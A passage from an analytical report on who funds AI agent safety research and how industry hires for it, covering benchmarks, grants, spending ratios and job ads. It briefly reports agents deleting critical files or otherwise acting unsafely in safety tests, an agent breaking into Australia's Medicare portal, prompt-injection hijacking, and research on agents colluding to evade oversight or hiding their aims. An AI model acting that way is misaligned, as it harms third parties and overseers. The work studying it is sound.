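An agent that earns 6 of a task's 10 points scores 0.3, and one that earns all 10 scores 1. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. It therefore earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it didn't finish (0.09 ÷ (0.5 × 0.697) ≈ 0.26). These results are far out of date, but they gave both sides of the debate about agents evidence to argue from, as Open Philanthropy had intended.

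Xu and colleagues ran every model in OpenHands, formerly called OpenDevin. The critic was right that the benchmark and the company's agent would be hard to separate, although testing models in an existing scaffold doesn't necessarily improve the scaffold.

Other researchers then used the benchmark, *TheAgentCompany*, for both kinds of research. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which is capability research by most definitions, built on it to study general-purpose agents with very large sets of tools. It used the benchmark because the environment was closer to real applications than those of other benchmarks, and the four websites allowed many more actions.

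*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) used three of the same websites to test safety. Neubig was again a coauthor, and the agents again ran in OpenHands. The 356 tasks include some in which the user means harm, some in which a simulated colleague does, and some in which everyone means well but the easiest way to do the job is unsafe, such as deleting critical system files to free up disk space.

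A language model classified agents' behavior as unsafe in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which they reached the risky step. Agents often failed before that step. Sonnet 4 did so in 39.7% of tasks, so it behaved unsafely in about 30% of all tasks (0.603 × 0.491). A more capable agent that reached the risky step in every task but was no more careful would behave unsafely in 49% of them.

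Incompetence also hid some of the danger at the risky step. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only harm that had happened, using a program that checked the state of the files and websites, the figure stayed at 49% for Sonnet 4 but dropped to 32% for o3-mini. The judge also counted failed attempts, which probably explains why the weaker model scored worse with the judge and better with the program.

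The Princeton grant is harder to trace. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which tests agents on software problems that involve images, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, Oracle and the National Science Foundation, but doesn't specify the grant. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, before the award, so the grant didn't fund it. Narasimhan also continued to build agents, including EnIGMA, a 2024 agent for hacking competitions, although nothing indicates that the grant paid for it.

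So the Carnegie Mellon benchmark, at least, helped both safety and capability research, and the same people did some of both. Whether it was good on balance depends on what would have happened without it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues would have needed to build or borrow other websites, which might have delayed them by some months. *TheMCPCompany* would have had the same problem.

The strongest complaint about the call may be that the money could have paid for other work, an issue Cotra's survey set aside. Someone who went through Open Philanthropy's grant database in late 2024 counted $28 million for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding those, funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the database was incomplete, but agreed that much of the year's money had gone to the call. His argument that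 good measurements can persuade people to pay for safeguards is plausible, but someone still has to develop those safeguards.

### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropy has funded much of the field. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing AI risk at about $330 million by 2023. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened another call for better capability evaluations, and its broader call for technical safety research that year was expected to pay out about $40 million. The British funder Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million to reducing AI risk in 2025.

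Only some of this money funds research on agents. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), for example, includes among its priorities for the year agents that collude to evade human oversight, and harm that arises from the interaction of many agents even though none of them is trying to cause it. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds similar work, such as research on how a few malicious agents can disrupt a group.

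Depending on a few donors is risky. The research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees suddenly lost their support.

Governments have since become important funders, and Britain has the largest programme specifically about agents. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £49.8 million on *Scaling Trust*, which aims to let people's agents deal with one another securely. Teams can get between £100,000 and £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. Up to another £10 million of the programme's money is for an arena where competitors can test agents against each other. The UK's AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from several countries.

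One part of Scaling Trust pays people to build open-source agents and components that can negotiate and reason about security. Open Philanthropy's call ruled out this kind of project. ARIA's approach makes sense if security has to be designed into agents from the start, but making agents better at negotiating also makes them more capable.

In the United States, the military research agency DARPA announced *AI Forge* on June 1, 2026, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The program will pay universities to work on 15 problems in understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack. One is to build secure closed environments for agents that might not be trustworthy. Another is to keep a group of agents working when an attacker has taken over some of its members.

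DARPA planned projects of up to a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each, and expected to fund several annually. Nearly 130 universities responded. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reported a limit of $1.5 million per project in the first round, not counting computing costs. In August 2026 it listed 129 institutions and no active projects. If the programme made five awards at the limit, it would spend $7.5 million and turn away most of the universities that applied.

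Even AI Forge has a mixed purpose. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF official, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" in a remark published with the announcement (NSF 2026). A smaller NSF grant, a $400,000 *CAREER* award to Yu Su at Ohio State University, openly combines capability and safety research. It covers a benchmark for web agents, two methods to make them plan and act better, and work on safety.

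| Programme | Amount | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks, 2023–2024 | $25 million | Measuring capability |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety call, 2025 | About $40 million expected | AI safety in general |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Secure dealings between agents |
| AI Forge, first round, 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project | Understanding, control and security |
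| Hewlett Foundation, 2026–2031 | $100 million | Security of new technology, including threats from AI |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10 million at launch | AI safety in general |

The amounts can't be added together because some are totals over several years and others are pledges. Much of the money will also go to work that has little to do with agents.

AI developers and several philanthropists contributed to the AI Safety Fund in the last row. The developers' spending on their own models is harder to determine because it doesn't appear in any grant database. That spending matters a lot because companies produced 87 of the 88 notable AI models that the Paris Peace Forum counted for 2025, and universities produced one. Outsiders can study the most advanced agents only under conditions the developers set.

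Investors also put money into companies that sell security, such as Gray Swan and Radware. Governments sometimes invest too. Italy's 2025 AI law sets aside up to €1 billion in venture capital for AI and cybersecurity companies. Investors expect a return, so this money will tend to favour defences that a company can sell over findings that anyone can use.

Funders are also slow. An American philanthropist told the Paris Peace Forum that funders probably need at least five months between opening a call for proposals and paying out the money. The AI Security Institute estimated that in early 2026 the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. If a researcher designs a hard hacking test for a grant application, agents may be able to handle tasks twice as long by the time the money arrives.

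### Where the ratio of 400 to 1 comes from

The Paris Peace Forum estimated that philanthropies spend about $1 a year on AI safety and security research for every $400 the world invests in advancing AI capabilities.

A reference at the end of the white paper explains the calculation. The capability side is global investment in developing AI, which the forum puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, based on Stanford's *AI Index Report*. The safety side is annual philanthropic funding, on the order of $200 million.

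If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, these two figures give a ratio of at least 1,000 to 1, not 400 to 1. Four hundred times $200 million is $80 billion.

The comparison is also lopsided because it includes all kinds of investment in capability but only donations to safety. The safety figure leaves out ARIA, AI Forge and the AI Security Institute, what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spend on making their own models safer, and what companies pay for security products. The table shows how much the result depends on what people count.

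| Yearly spending counted as safety and security | $80 billion on capabilities | $200 billion on capabilities | $400 billion on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 400 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
| $500 million | 160 to 1 | 400 to 1 | 800 to 1 |
| $1 billion | 80 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 400 to 1 |

The ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It would still be very large, so the forum's broader point about philanthropy holds. But the ratio doesn't show how the world divides its spending on agents, because neither of the two figures it compares is specific to agents.

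A large ratio also doesn't prove that the next dollar should go to safety. A filter against prompt injection might cost a few million dollars to develop, while a new data centre costs billions, so there is no reason to expect equal spending on the two. A funder needs to know how much good an extra grant would do. The forum thinks the way money reaches researchers is a bigger problem than the total amount. Safety funders and cybersecurity funders each support their own field, and reviewers from one field often reject proposals that depend on the other.

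### What a grant adds

Funders call the difference that a grant makes its counterfactual value:

counterfactual value = value of what happens with the grant − value of what would have happened without it

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. The first is a filter against prompt injection that would prevent $6 million of damage a year. A security company would release an equally good filter four months later anyway, so the grant would prevent only $2 million of damage (6 × 4/12). The second project would stop agents that belong to different companies from passing attacks on to each other. It would prevent $3 million of damage a year, and nobody else would develop it for two years. That grant would prevent $6 million of damage, three times as much as the first, even though the filter prevents more damage per year.

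In *Multi-Agent Security*, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives priority to work that it thinks is unlikely to happen without its support. It is therefore unlikely to fund projects that have significant commercial value or that private companies could be expected to develop. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* thesis applies a similar test, that an ARIA programme should aim for something unlikely to be achieved without the agency. DARPA argues that industry neglects the problems on its list because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

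The test is hard to apply because applicants have a strong incentive to claim that nobody else would do their project, and companies rarely announce what they will release next year. A funder may also have a good reason to pay for something that a company would build anyway. If the company keeps its filter secret, other developers can't use it and researchers can't easily check it, whereas AI Forge expects its universities to release their work under open licences.

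Counterfactuals also matter when judging the harm a grant might do. Cotton-Barratt, for example, argued that capability researchers would have found another benchmark. Funders should be as sceptical of this argument as of an applicant's claim to be irreplaceable, because both depend on a guess about what other people would have done.

### Which agent problems customers will pay to solve

A company will usually pay to fix a problem if it bears the loss itself and can tell whether the fix works. Many problems with AI agents fail one of these conditions.

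| Problem | Who loses most | Will customers pay for a solution? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant often deletes the wrong messages | Its user | Yes |
| A stranger's email hijacks a company's assistant | The company and the people whose data it holds | Yes, but probably too little |
| An agent breaks into somebody else's system | The owner of that system | Not unless the law makes them |
| Agents from different companies pass on attacks | Many companies, a little each | Each may wait for the others |
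| A future agent hides its aims from its overseers | Possibly everyone | Not enough, and probably too late |

Developers have much more reason to fix frequent mistakes than very rare ones, because users notice frequent mistakes and switch to another product.

There is clearly a market for protection against prompt injection, since security worries are holding back the adoption of agents. Open Philanthropy noted in 2023 that some researchers thought poor resistance to attacks was limiting the commercial success of language models. Developers have responded, though not equally, as the hijacking tests showed. Customers can't easily reward the better developers, because most developers publish little about how safe their agents are.

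Customers will also pay too little when the damage falls on other people. The defence in the earlier cost example was worth buying if attackers made at least one attempt per 1,120 tasks, but that assumed the buyer bore all $2,000 of the damage from a successful attack. Suppose the attacker steals clients' data, and only $200 of the damage falls on the company that owns the assistant. The defence then saves the company a tenth as much per attempt, so it pays for itself only if there is at least one attempt per 112 tasks. At any rate of attack between those two, the company would lose money by buying the defence, even though society as a whole would benefit.

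A law that made the company pay for the whole loss would close the gap without any research grant. This is probably the better remedy when a good defence exists but companies aren't buying it. It does less for problems that nobody knows how to solve yet.

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is an extreme case of damage to outsiders. The portal's owner wasn't OpenAI's customer and had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested its agents. OpenAI got bad publicity and tightened its testing afterwards, so companies don't ignore such harm completely, but publicity can only influence them if somebody discovers the harm.

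Agents from different companies need common rules for proving who they act for and what they may do if they are to deal with one another safely. Every company would benefit from such rules, even if it contributed nothing, so each has a reason to wait for others to develop them. ARIA's programme is therefore a sensible use of public money, as is research on agents that collude, which has few customers today.

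Developers have some commercial reason to fund research on whether agents hide their aims, because they don't want to sell an agent that deceives its users. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for work on deception. However, a developer racing its competitors will tend to spend only enough to fix the deception that customers notice, and the most serious deception would be the kind they don't.

The Cooperative AI Foundation mostly leaves commercially valuable security work to companies, which is therefore a reasonable rule for products such as filters but a poor one for testing whether they work. A company that sells a filter gains little by paying an independent team to break it and publish the results, and the customers who would benefit are too scattered to hire a team together. A funder could leave filter development to companies and still fund independent attempts to break the filters.

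## Job advertisements and pay: how much industry wants safety expertise

A company can buy a filter for its agents, but it still needs someone to choose the filter, set it up and answer for whatever goes wrong. Job ads therefore also show what companies will pay for. Several reports in 2026 described fast growth in AI safety and security jobs, but most of those jobs have little to do with research on agents.

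### What the headline figures count

The most quoted figure comes from LinkedIn, which announced on October 1, 2026 that AI safety roles had grown by 91% in a year. Another comes from Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, a report by the AI Workforce Consortium, which the network equipment company founded. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026) covers the American security market as a whole. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) describes a new tracker from the SANS Institute, a security training company. *The hottest new job pays over $200k to stop AI* (Royle, 2026) uses data from Ladders, a site for jobs that pay six figures.

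| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | "AI safety roles" | Past year, as of October 2026 | Up 91% |
| AI Workforce Consortium | Share of cybersecurity ads in G7 countries that require AI skills | October 2025 to March 2026, against a year earlier | 28.5%, up from 14.2% |
| Reported by Curry | US cybersecurity ads | Through September 2026 | Down 26.4% |
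| SANS Institute | Open jobs in AI security | October 2026 | Hundreds |
| Ladders | Ads paying $100,000 or more that require AI ethics experience | First eight and a half months of 2026, against a year earlier | 2,529, up 36% |

LinkedIn's figure is the hardest to use. It appeared in a press release for an AI agent that LinkedIn sells to recruiters. The release doesn't define an AI safety role, give the number of roles, or name the countries covered. It is also unclear whether "roles" means vacancies or people in jobs, although the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, in its article *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), took it to mean vacancies.

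The consortium analysed 24 months of data from the recruitment firms Cornerstone and Indeed, according to Markovic (2026) in *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*. Its main result is that the share of ads requiring AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5% in a year. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reported that total demand rose 9.5% over the same year, so the number of ads requiring AI skills rose by about 120% (1.095 × 28.5 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 2.2).

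However, many of these employers want people who can use AI rather than protect it. The five most common skills are Python, prompt and context engineering, AI security, agent orchestration and machine learning operations. Only AI security is specifically about protecting AI. An advertisement for an analyst who uses an agent to sort security alerts counts the same as one for an engineer who stops strangers from hijacking an email assistant. Employers are also adding AI to all kinds of job descriptions. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that the number of US roles requiring AI literacy rose 70% in a year, so some of the doubling in cybersecurity probably reflects that wider trend.

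The 26.4% fall in the United States and the 9.5% rise across the G7 could both be right, because the G7 data stop in March and include six other countries.

### How a small field can double while the market shrinks

Growth rates are often highest in the smallest categories. "Digital forensics analyst" was the fastest-growing job title in the consortium's data, up 453%, but Markovic notes that the total number of ads was still small. The invented numbers below show what can happen when the rest of the market is shrinking.

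| Ads in one country | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent security | 200 | 400 | +100% |
| All other cybersecurity | 19,800 | 14,600 | −26% |
| Total | 20,000 | 15,000 | −25% |

A headline saying that demand for agent security had doubled would be true, but it would leave out that employers dropped 26 other ads for every agent security ad they added. Agent security would still make up less than 3% of the market, and people who used to apply for the 5,200 jobs no longer advertised might now apply for the new ones.

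A rising share of ads can similarly overstate growth in their number when the market shrinks. If the share of ads that require AI skills doubled while the total number of ads fell by 26.4%, the number requiring AI skills would rise by only about 47% (2 × 0.736 = 1.47).

### Which jobs count as AI safety

People use "AI safety" to describe very different jobs. InternetUA illustrated LinkedIn's 91% figure with a data scientist at OpenAI, an analyst at Anthropic whose work includes child protection, a child-safety strategist at Google and a compliance manager at Meta. None of them has a job researching agents. The table lists some other jobs from 2026.

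| Kind of work | Job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Researcher, OpenAI | $445,000 |
| Safety engineering | Software engineer, OpenAI | $207,000 to $385,000, plus equity |
| Safety data analysis | Data scientist, OpenAI | $230,000 to $325,000 |
| Agent risk | Agentic risk analyst, OpenAI | $288,000 to $425,000 |
| Child safety and other policy | Analyst, Anthropic | Up to $285,000 |
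| Child-safety policy | Strategist, Google | Up to $239,000, plus bonus and shares |
| Compliance | Programme manager, Meta | Up to $209,000, plus bonus and shares |
| Compliance | Director for AI governance, Walmart | Up to $416,000 |

The researcher's pay figure comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, the software engineer's from an OpenAI ad, and the data scientist's from OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* (2026). The agentic risk analyst role appears in Bennett's June 2026 article for the job board Zero G Talent. The other figures come from InternetUA and Royle. Where the table says "up to", the figure is the most the employer offers, and many people will get less.

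Red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, can fall into more than one of these categories. A red-teaming job might involve original research on how models hide their aims or running known attacks against a bank's chatbot before each release, and the job title doesn't always make clear which.

Most of the jobs outside AI companies seem to be in compliance. In the ads that Ladders analysed, "governance" appeared in 36% of the text around the AI ethics requirement and "compliance" in 32%, compared with 13% for "bias" and 8% for "fairness". Only two of the 5,613 ads requiring AI ethics had the title "AI ethicist". Marc Cenedella, who founded Ladders, told Royle that companies hire compliance directors, risk managers and engineers and then add responsibility for the AI's behaviour to the job.

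### How much of the demand is for research on agents

None of these sources counts jobs in agent safety research separately, so the estimate below combines several weak numbers with some guesses. It covers jobs open at any one time.

Ladders counted 2,529 ads for governance jobs over about 37 weeks. If each stayed up for six weeks, about 410 were open at once (2,529 × 6 ÷ 37). The SANS tracker gives "hundreds" for security, which can reasonably be read as 500.

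Vacancies in safety research are harder to estimate. *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, a post by the data vendor Thinknum, counted 451 open jobs at OpenAI. If a tenth of those were in safety research, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had as many, the three companies would have about 135 such vacancies. Twenty smaller employers with four vacancies each would bring the total to about 215. Four is the number the AI Security Institute had in October 2026, not counting invitations to express an interest.

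| Kind of work | Jobs open at once | Share mainly about agents | Jobs mainly about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and compliance | 410 | 10% | 41 |
| Security | 500 | 25% | 125 |
| Safety research | 215 | 40% | 86 |
| Total | 1,125 | 22% | 252 |

The shares in the third column are guesses. The 40% has a little support, since three of the AI Security Institute's eight listings had titles about agents or autonomous systems. The governance share is low because most of those jobs cover every kind of AI a company uses.

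On these assumptions, research makes up about a fifth of the demand, and so does work on agents, but research on agents makes up only 8%. If the number of research jobs is off by a factor of two in either direction, that 8% could be anywhere from 4% to 13%. The estimate also leaves out the ordinary cybersecurity jobs that now require AI skills, and including them would make research's share much smaller.

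A broader definition of work on agents would give a much higher figure. A compliance manager at a bank, for example, may spend a good part of her week on agents even though her job title doesn't mention them. Cenedella thinks agents are a large part of why companies are hiring, because an agent that does something dumb, such as moving money to the wrong place, "is a huge liability".

### Hiring and pay for people who build agents

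Jobs on the building side have grown faster from a larger base. In the same release as the 91% figure, LinkedIn reported 226% growth in demand for forward-deployed experts, who work inside a customer's business to fit AI to its needs, which now often means setting up agents. The Next Web's *The seven new job titles that AI created* cites Indeed data showing about 19 times as many ads for forward-deployed engineers in January 2026 as a year before. Agnihotri's (2026) *AI Hiring Boom Pushes FDE Jobs Higher, but Questions Remain* reports a rise of 1,807% in India in the year to June, also about 19-fold.

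Neither those percentages nor the 91% shows how big the field is. But Hale (2026), in *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*, reports thousands of these engineers at two companies, while the SANS tracker lists hundreds of AI security openings across all the businesses it covers. A ratio of the two figures wouldn't be meaningful, because the first counts staff and the second counts vacancies.

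Job ads allow a slightly better comparison. According to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*, LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related job postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025, including 75,000 for AI engineers, or about 25,000 a year. Ladders' count of AI ethics ads comes to about 3,600 a year (2,529 × 12 ÷ 8.5), so there would be about seven ads for AI engineers for every one that requires AI ethics. The true ratio could be quite different, because the two sites cover different years and Ladders counted only jobs that pay at least $100,000.

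The total of 639,000 includes some safety jobs as well as capability jobs. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing measures often group together AI roles that need very different skills. The data company Lightcast, for example, counts an ad as an AI job if it lists even one AI skill. That definition includes jobs in AI ethics and governance, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026).

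Many AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers adapt existing models to a particular business. Ngo would call that applications work, and it does little to make agents in general more capable. Neither count separates out the researchers, so the gap between safety research and capability research could be much smaller than seven to one, or larger.

Pay is easier to compare, but only within a company. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that the typical American AI job ad lists about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. Royle (2026), in *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars*, puts salaries in the top AI jobs at $236,000. OpenAI's safety jobs often pay more than both AI figures, but that mostly reflects high pay across the company. Thinknum made the more useful comparison, within OpenAI, and found that the company pays a premium for jobs on its Security and Safety Systems teams,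 though those jobs may be more senior than its average job.

At the top of the market, capability research has paid much more than safety work. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was offering $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, a senior job that covers harms such as cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Fortune (2025) had described companies paying millions of dollars for leading researchers who train general-purpose models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million packages, though as a competitor he had reason to exaggerate. The comparison is also inexact because the $555,000 excludes equity, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company.

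An engineer who chooses safety over capability work at a large AI company probably doesn't have to accept a lower salary, but someone who could be among the world's best-paid capability researchers might earn much less in safety.

### Who hires, and why

AI developers have the most advanced models and get the blame when something goes wrong, so they employ safety researchers. They also hire people to work on more ordinary problems. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* lists fraud, abuse and the protection of vulnerable users alongside misalignment, with the work spread over three teams. IBTimes UK also points to a financial motive, as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors and regulators were looking closely at how it handled risk.

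Demand for safety expertise can shift quickly between developers. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (March 2025), by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reported fewer safety-relevant ads from OpenAI over the previous year and more from Google DeepMind.

Evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the AI Security Institute employ far fewer people, but a larger share of them work on research. These organizations depend on developers for access to models and on grants or public money for funding, so their budgets are more likely to follow political concern than sales. Incidents can raise that concern. According to Cisco's report, in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for a collective response and warned that the timeline was months, not years.

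Security vendors hire because their customers want to use agents without having them hijacked. The vendors need engineers who can turn research into a product and red-teamers who can test the product.

The companies that deploy agents may be the largest group. They include retailers such as Walmart, but finance is growing fastest. Ladders found that finance and insurance employers increased their AI ethics ads from 104 to 238, with Moody's, Citi and Deutsche Bank posting the most. Royle attributes much of the demand to fear of regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. Cenedella calls a $200,000 salary "pretty cheap insurance". Insurers could also push companies to hire such people by making it a condition of cover, but there is no sign of this in the hiring figures.

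As with the security products they buy, these companies mostly hire people to prevent losses that they would bear themselves, such as a fine.

### Whether there is a shortage of skilled people

Most organisations that report a shortage sell something that would help fix it. SANS sells security courses, and LinkedIn and Zero G Talent make money from recruitment. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) lists the founders of the AI Workforce Consortium as Cisco, Accenture, Cornerstone, Eightfold AI, Google, IBM, Indeed, Intel, Microsoft and SAP. Several of these companies sell security products or hiring software. These organisations' data may be accurate, but they have a reason to publish the numbers that sound most urgent.

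eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Report Shows How AI Agents Are Changing Cybersecurity Jobs* gives a popular figure of more than 4.8 million unfilled cybersecurity positions worldwide. That is hard to believe as a count of vacancies, because the whole American economy had 7.08 million job openings in August 2026, according to Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*. The figure looks more like an estimate of how many extra people organisations ought to employ.

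Pay is better evidence of scarcity. In the United States, the median advertised pay for cybersecurity jobs that require AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity jobs. But this comparison doesn't adjust for experience, and employers may ask for AI skills mostly in senior jobs, which would pay more anyway.

The consortium's own figures also suggest that employers are making the problem worse. Ads with senior titles grew by 65.0% in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. Employers who badly needed staff would normally train beginners. In a Cisco survey of 8,000 security leaders, 49% named hands-on experience with AI agents among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates. Few beginners have had a chance to get that experience, and they won't get it unless somebody hires them.

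Bennett describes a more uneven market, in which hundreds of people apply for general AI safety jobs while jobs in red-teaming and integrity engineering (detecting and preventing misuse) go unfilled. He was writing for a job board, but the pattern is plausible because a field can have too many applicants overall and still have too few specialists.

### What ads can't show

The number of job ads can differ from the number of vacancies. Four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's job board were invitations to express interest, including one for technical work on controlling agents. The institute may hire several people that way or nobody. Ads can also stay up after a company has filled the job or lost the budget for it.

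Duplicate ads are another problem. OpenAI's ad for safety data scientists appeared on its own site and on a job board run by Glynn Capital, an investment firm, so a careless count would include it twice. But the ad was for data scientists on several teams, so counting it once would miss some of the jobs. If the share of duplicates stays the same from year to year, it distorts estimates of the market's size but not its growth rate. A tracker that adds job boards, however, can report growth when employers haven't added any jobs.

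Lightcast counts only jobs that employers advertise online. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with many years of experience but may not advertise those jobs publicly. Counts of ads may therefore miss many of the most senior safety jobs, as well as people who move from capability to safety work inside the same company.

Relabelling has the opposite effect. If a bank adds a sentence about AI to its usual ad for a risk manager, the number of ads that mention AI ethics goes up by one, but the bank hires no more people than before. The person it hires may spend nearly all their time on the old duties. Cenedella's description of how companies fill these jobs suggests that relabelling accounts for a good part of Ladders' 36% rise.

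Above all, ads don't show how many qualified people apply. Dan Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, says job seekers now send out 30% more applications than before the pandemic, and that employers find it harder to tell who can do the job. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 advertised jobs in agent security. If 5% of them can do the work, half of the jobs will stay empty, but if 20% can, there are two qualified candidates for every job.

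## Career fit: what each kind of work asks for and where it leads

The number of applicants qualified for agent security jobs depends on how many skills carry over from other work. People who build agents already have many of the skills needed to secure them, and people who secure computers have others. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists AI security and technical safety research as separate career paths, and the two also require different skills.

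### Skills in common and skills apart

Capability work and safety work both need people who can program well, run an agent thousands of times in a closed environment, work out from the logs why a run went wrong, and build tests. Someone who can write a grader that checks whether an agent deleted a dentist's appointment from a calendar can also write one that checks whether it sent a client's file to a stranger.

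The table shows where the work on an email assistant starts to differ.

| Task | Making the assistant more capable | Making it safer or more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose test cases | Sample the requests that users usually make | Pick a harmful outcome and look for anything that causes it |
| Train the model | Run large-scale training to raise average scores | Train against attacks or bad habits, then check for new ones |
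| Change the scaffold | Add tools and memory, release them, see what users do | Cut permissions, isolate the agent, record what it does |
| Decide when to stop | The gain holds up on new tasks | Skilled people have tried to cause the harm and failed |

Security engineers usually start with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and what they can already reach. For the assistant, one attacker might be a stranger who wants the client list and can send it email but can't log in. Capability researchers rarely need to think about attackers this way, but they need skills that security engineers rarely have, such as keeping a huge training run stable or judging which of twenty small changes to a product is worth keeping.

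80,000 Hours' *AI security* says a security specialist can learn about AI much more easily than someone else can quickly become good at security. It says the work still resembles conventional information security, and it stresses a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could be vulnerable. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* also names a shortage of people with security experience as a main bottleneck, although it covers problems like protecting model weights from theft rather than agents in particular.

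This advice suits work on the parts of an agent that resemble ordinary computer systems. It probably doesn't suit work on making a model resist prompt injection, because the hard part there is training the model. Much agent safety research is also closer to machine learning than to security. Anthropic's listed topics for its 2026 research fellows include scalable oversight, interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them.

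Job titles don't always show which kind of research a job involves. OpenAI's listing for a "Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats" on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* is for someone to evaluate and reduce the security risks of advanced agents. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised for AI security fellows to speed up the use of AI to defend code and infrastructure. A fellow who makes Claude better at finding software flaws is doing security work but also making an agent more capable. Someone who wants to stop strangers from hijacking agents would fit the OpenAI job better.

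Evaluators such as METR mostly need people who can build tests for dangerous capabilities, and government institutes need them too. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) points out that the American and British institutes use many of the same skills as the companies but can't match their pay.

### Ways in

Many people enter safety research through a fellowship. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) calls MATS the largest and best-known technical programme. Its fellows each work full-time with a mentor, for 12 weeks according to cleverhack and 10 according to MATS. Programmes for people who already have a security career include M3, a new paid fellowship for senior professionals, and a part-time one described in Effective Altruism's *AI Security Fellowship*. The security company Trail of Bits offers doctoral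 candidates and recent graduates a year of original research (*Machine Learning Security Research Fellow*).

| Programme | Who it is for | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | New researchers in alignment, transparency and security | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing |
| Anthropic Fellows | Technical people, whatever their experience | Four months, with funding and a mentor |
| Astra Fellowship | People moving into full-time safety work | Five months, $8,400 a month |
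| LASR Labs | Small teams that take a project through to publication | 13 weeks, £15,000 |
| ARENA | Engineers who want to learn alignment methods | 4–5 weeks, all costs covered |
| AI Security Fellowship | Experienced cybersecurity professionals | Four months, part-time and remote |
| M3 | Senior security professionals | Paid |
| Trail of Bits | Doctoral candidates and recent graduates | One year |

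Competition for places is stiff. According to cleverhack, a roadmap posted on LessWrong in May 2026 put acceptance rates at 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones. It put the rate for Anthropic's fellowship at about 1.6%, or a little over 30 places for more than 2,000 applications.

Anthropic says that over 80% of its first cohort of fellows produced papers and over 40% joined the company full-time. At the same rate, about 13 fellows from a group of 32 would join, or roughly one for every 150 applicants. Anthropic doesn't break down where the other fellows went.

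MATS admits people without a doctorate. Among the alumni covered by *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification when they took part, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. cleverhack says MATS frequently leads to a job at a big AI company, but gives no rate.

These figures are less useful to an applicant than they look. Anthropic published the 40% success rate in an announcement meant to attract more applicants. The rate covers one early cohort and leaves out everyone Anthropic turned down. People who get into a program with a 1.6% acceptance rate would probably have found good jobs anyway, so the 40% doesn't show how much the fellowship helped. Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would be much more informative.

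Alumni surveys are also incomplete, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply. If a programme has 100 alumni, half of them answer, and 80% of those work in safety, the true share of all alumni working in safety could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

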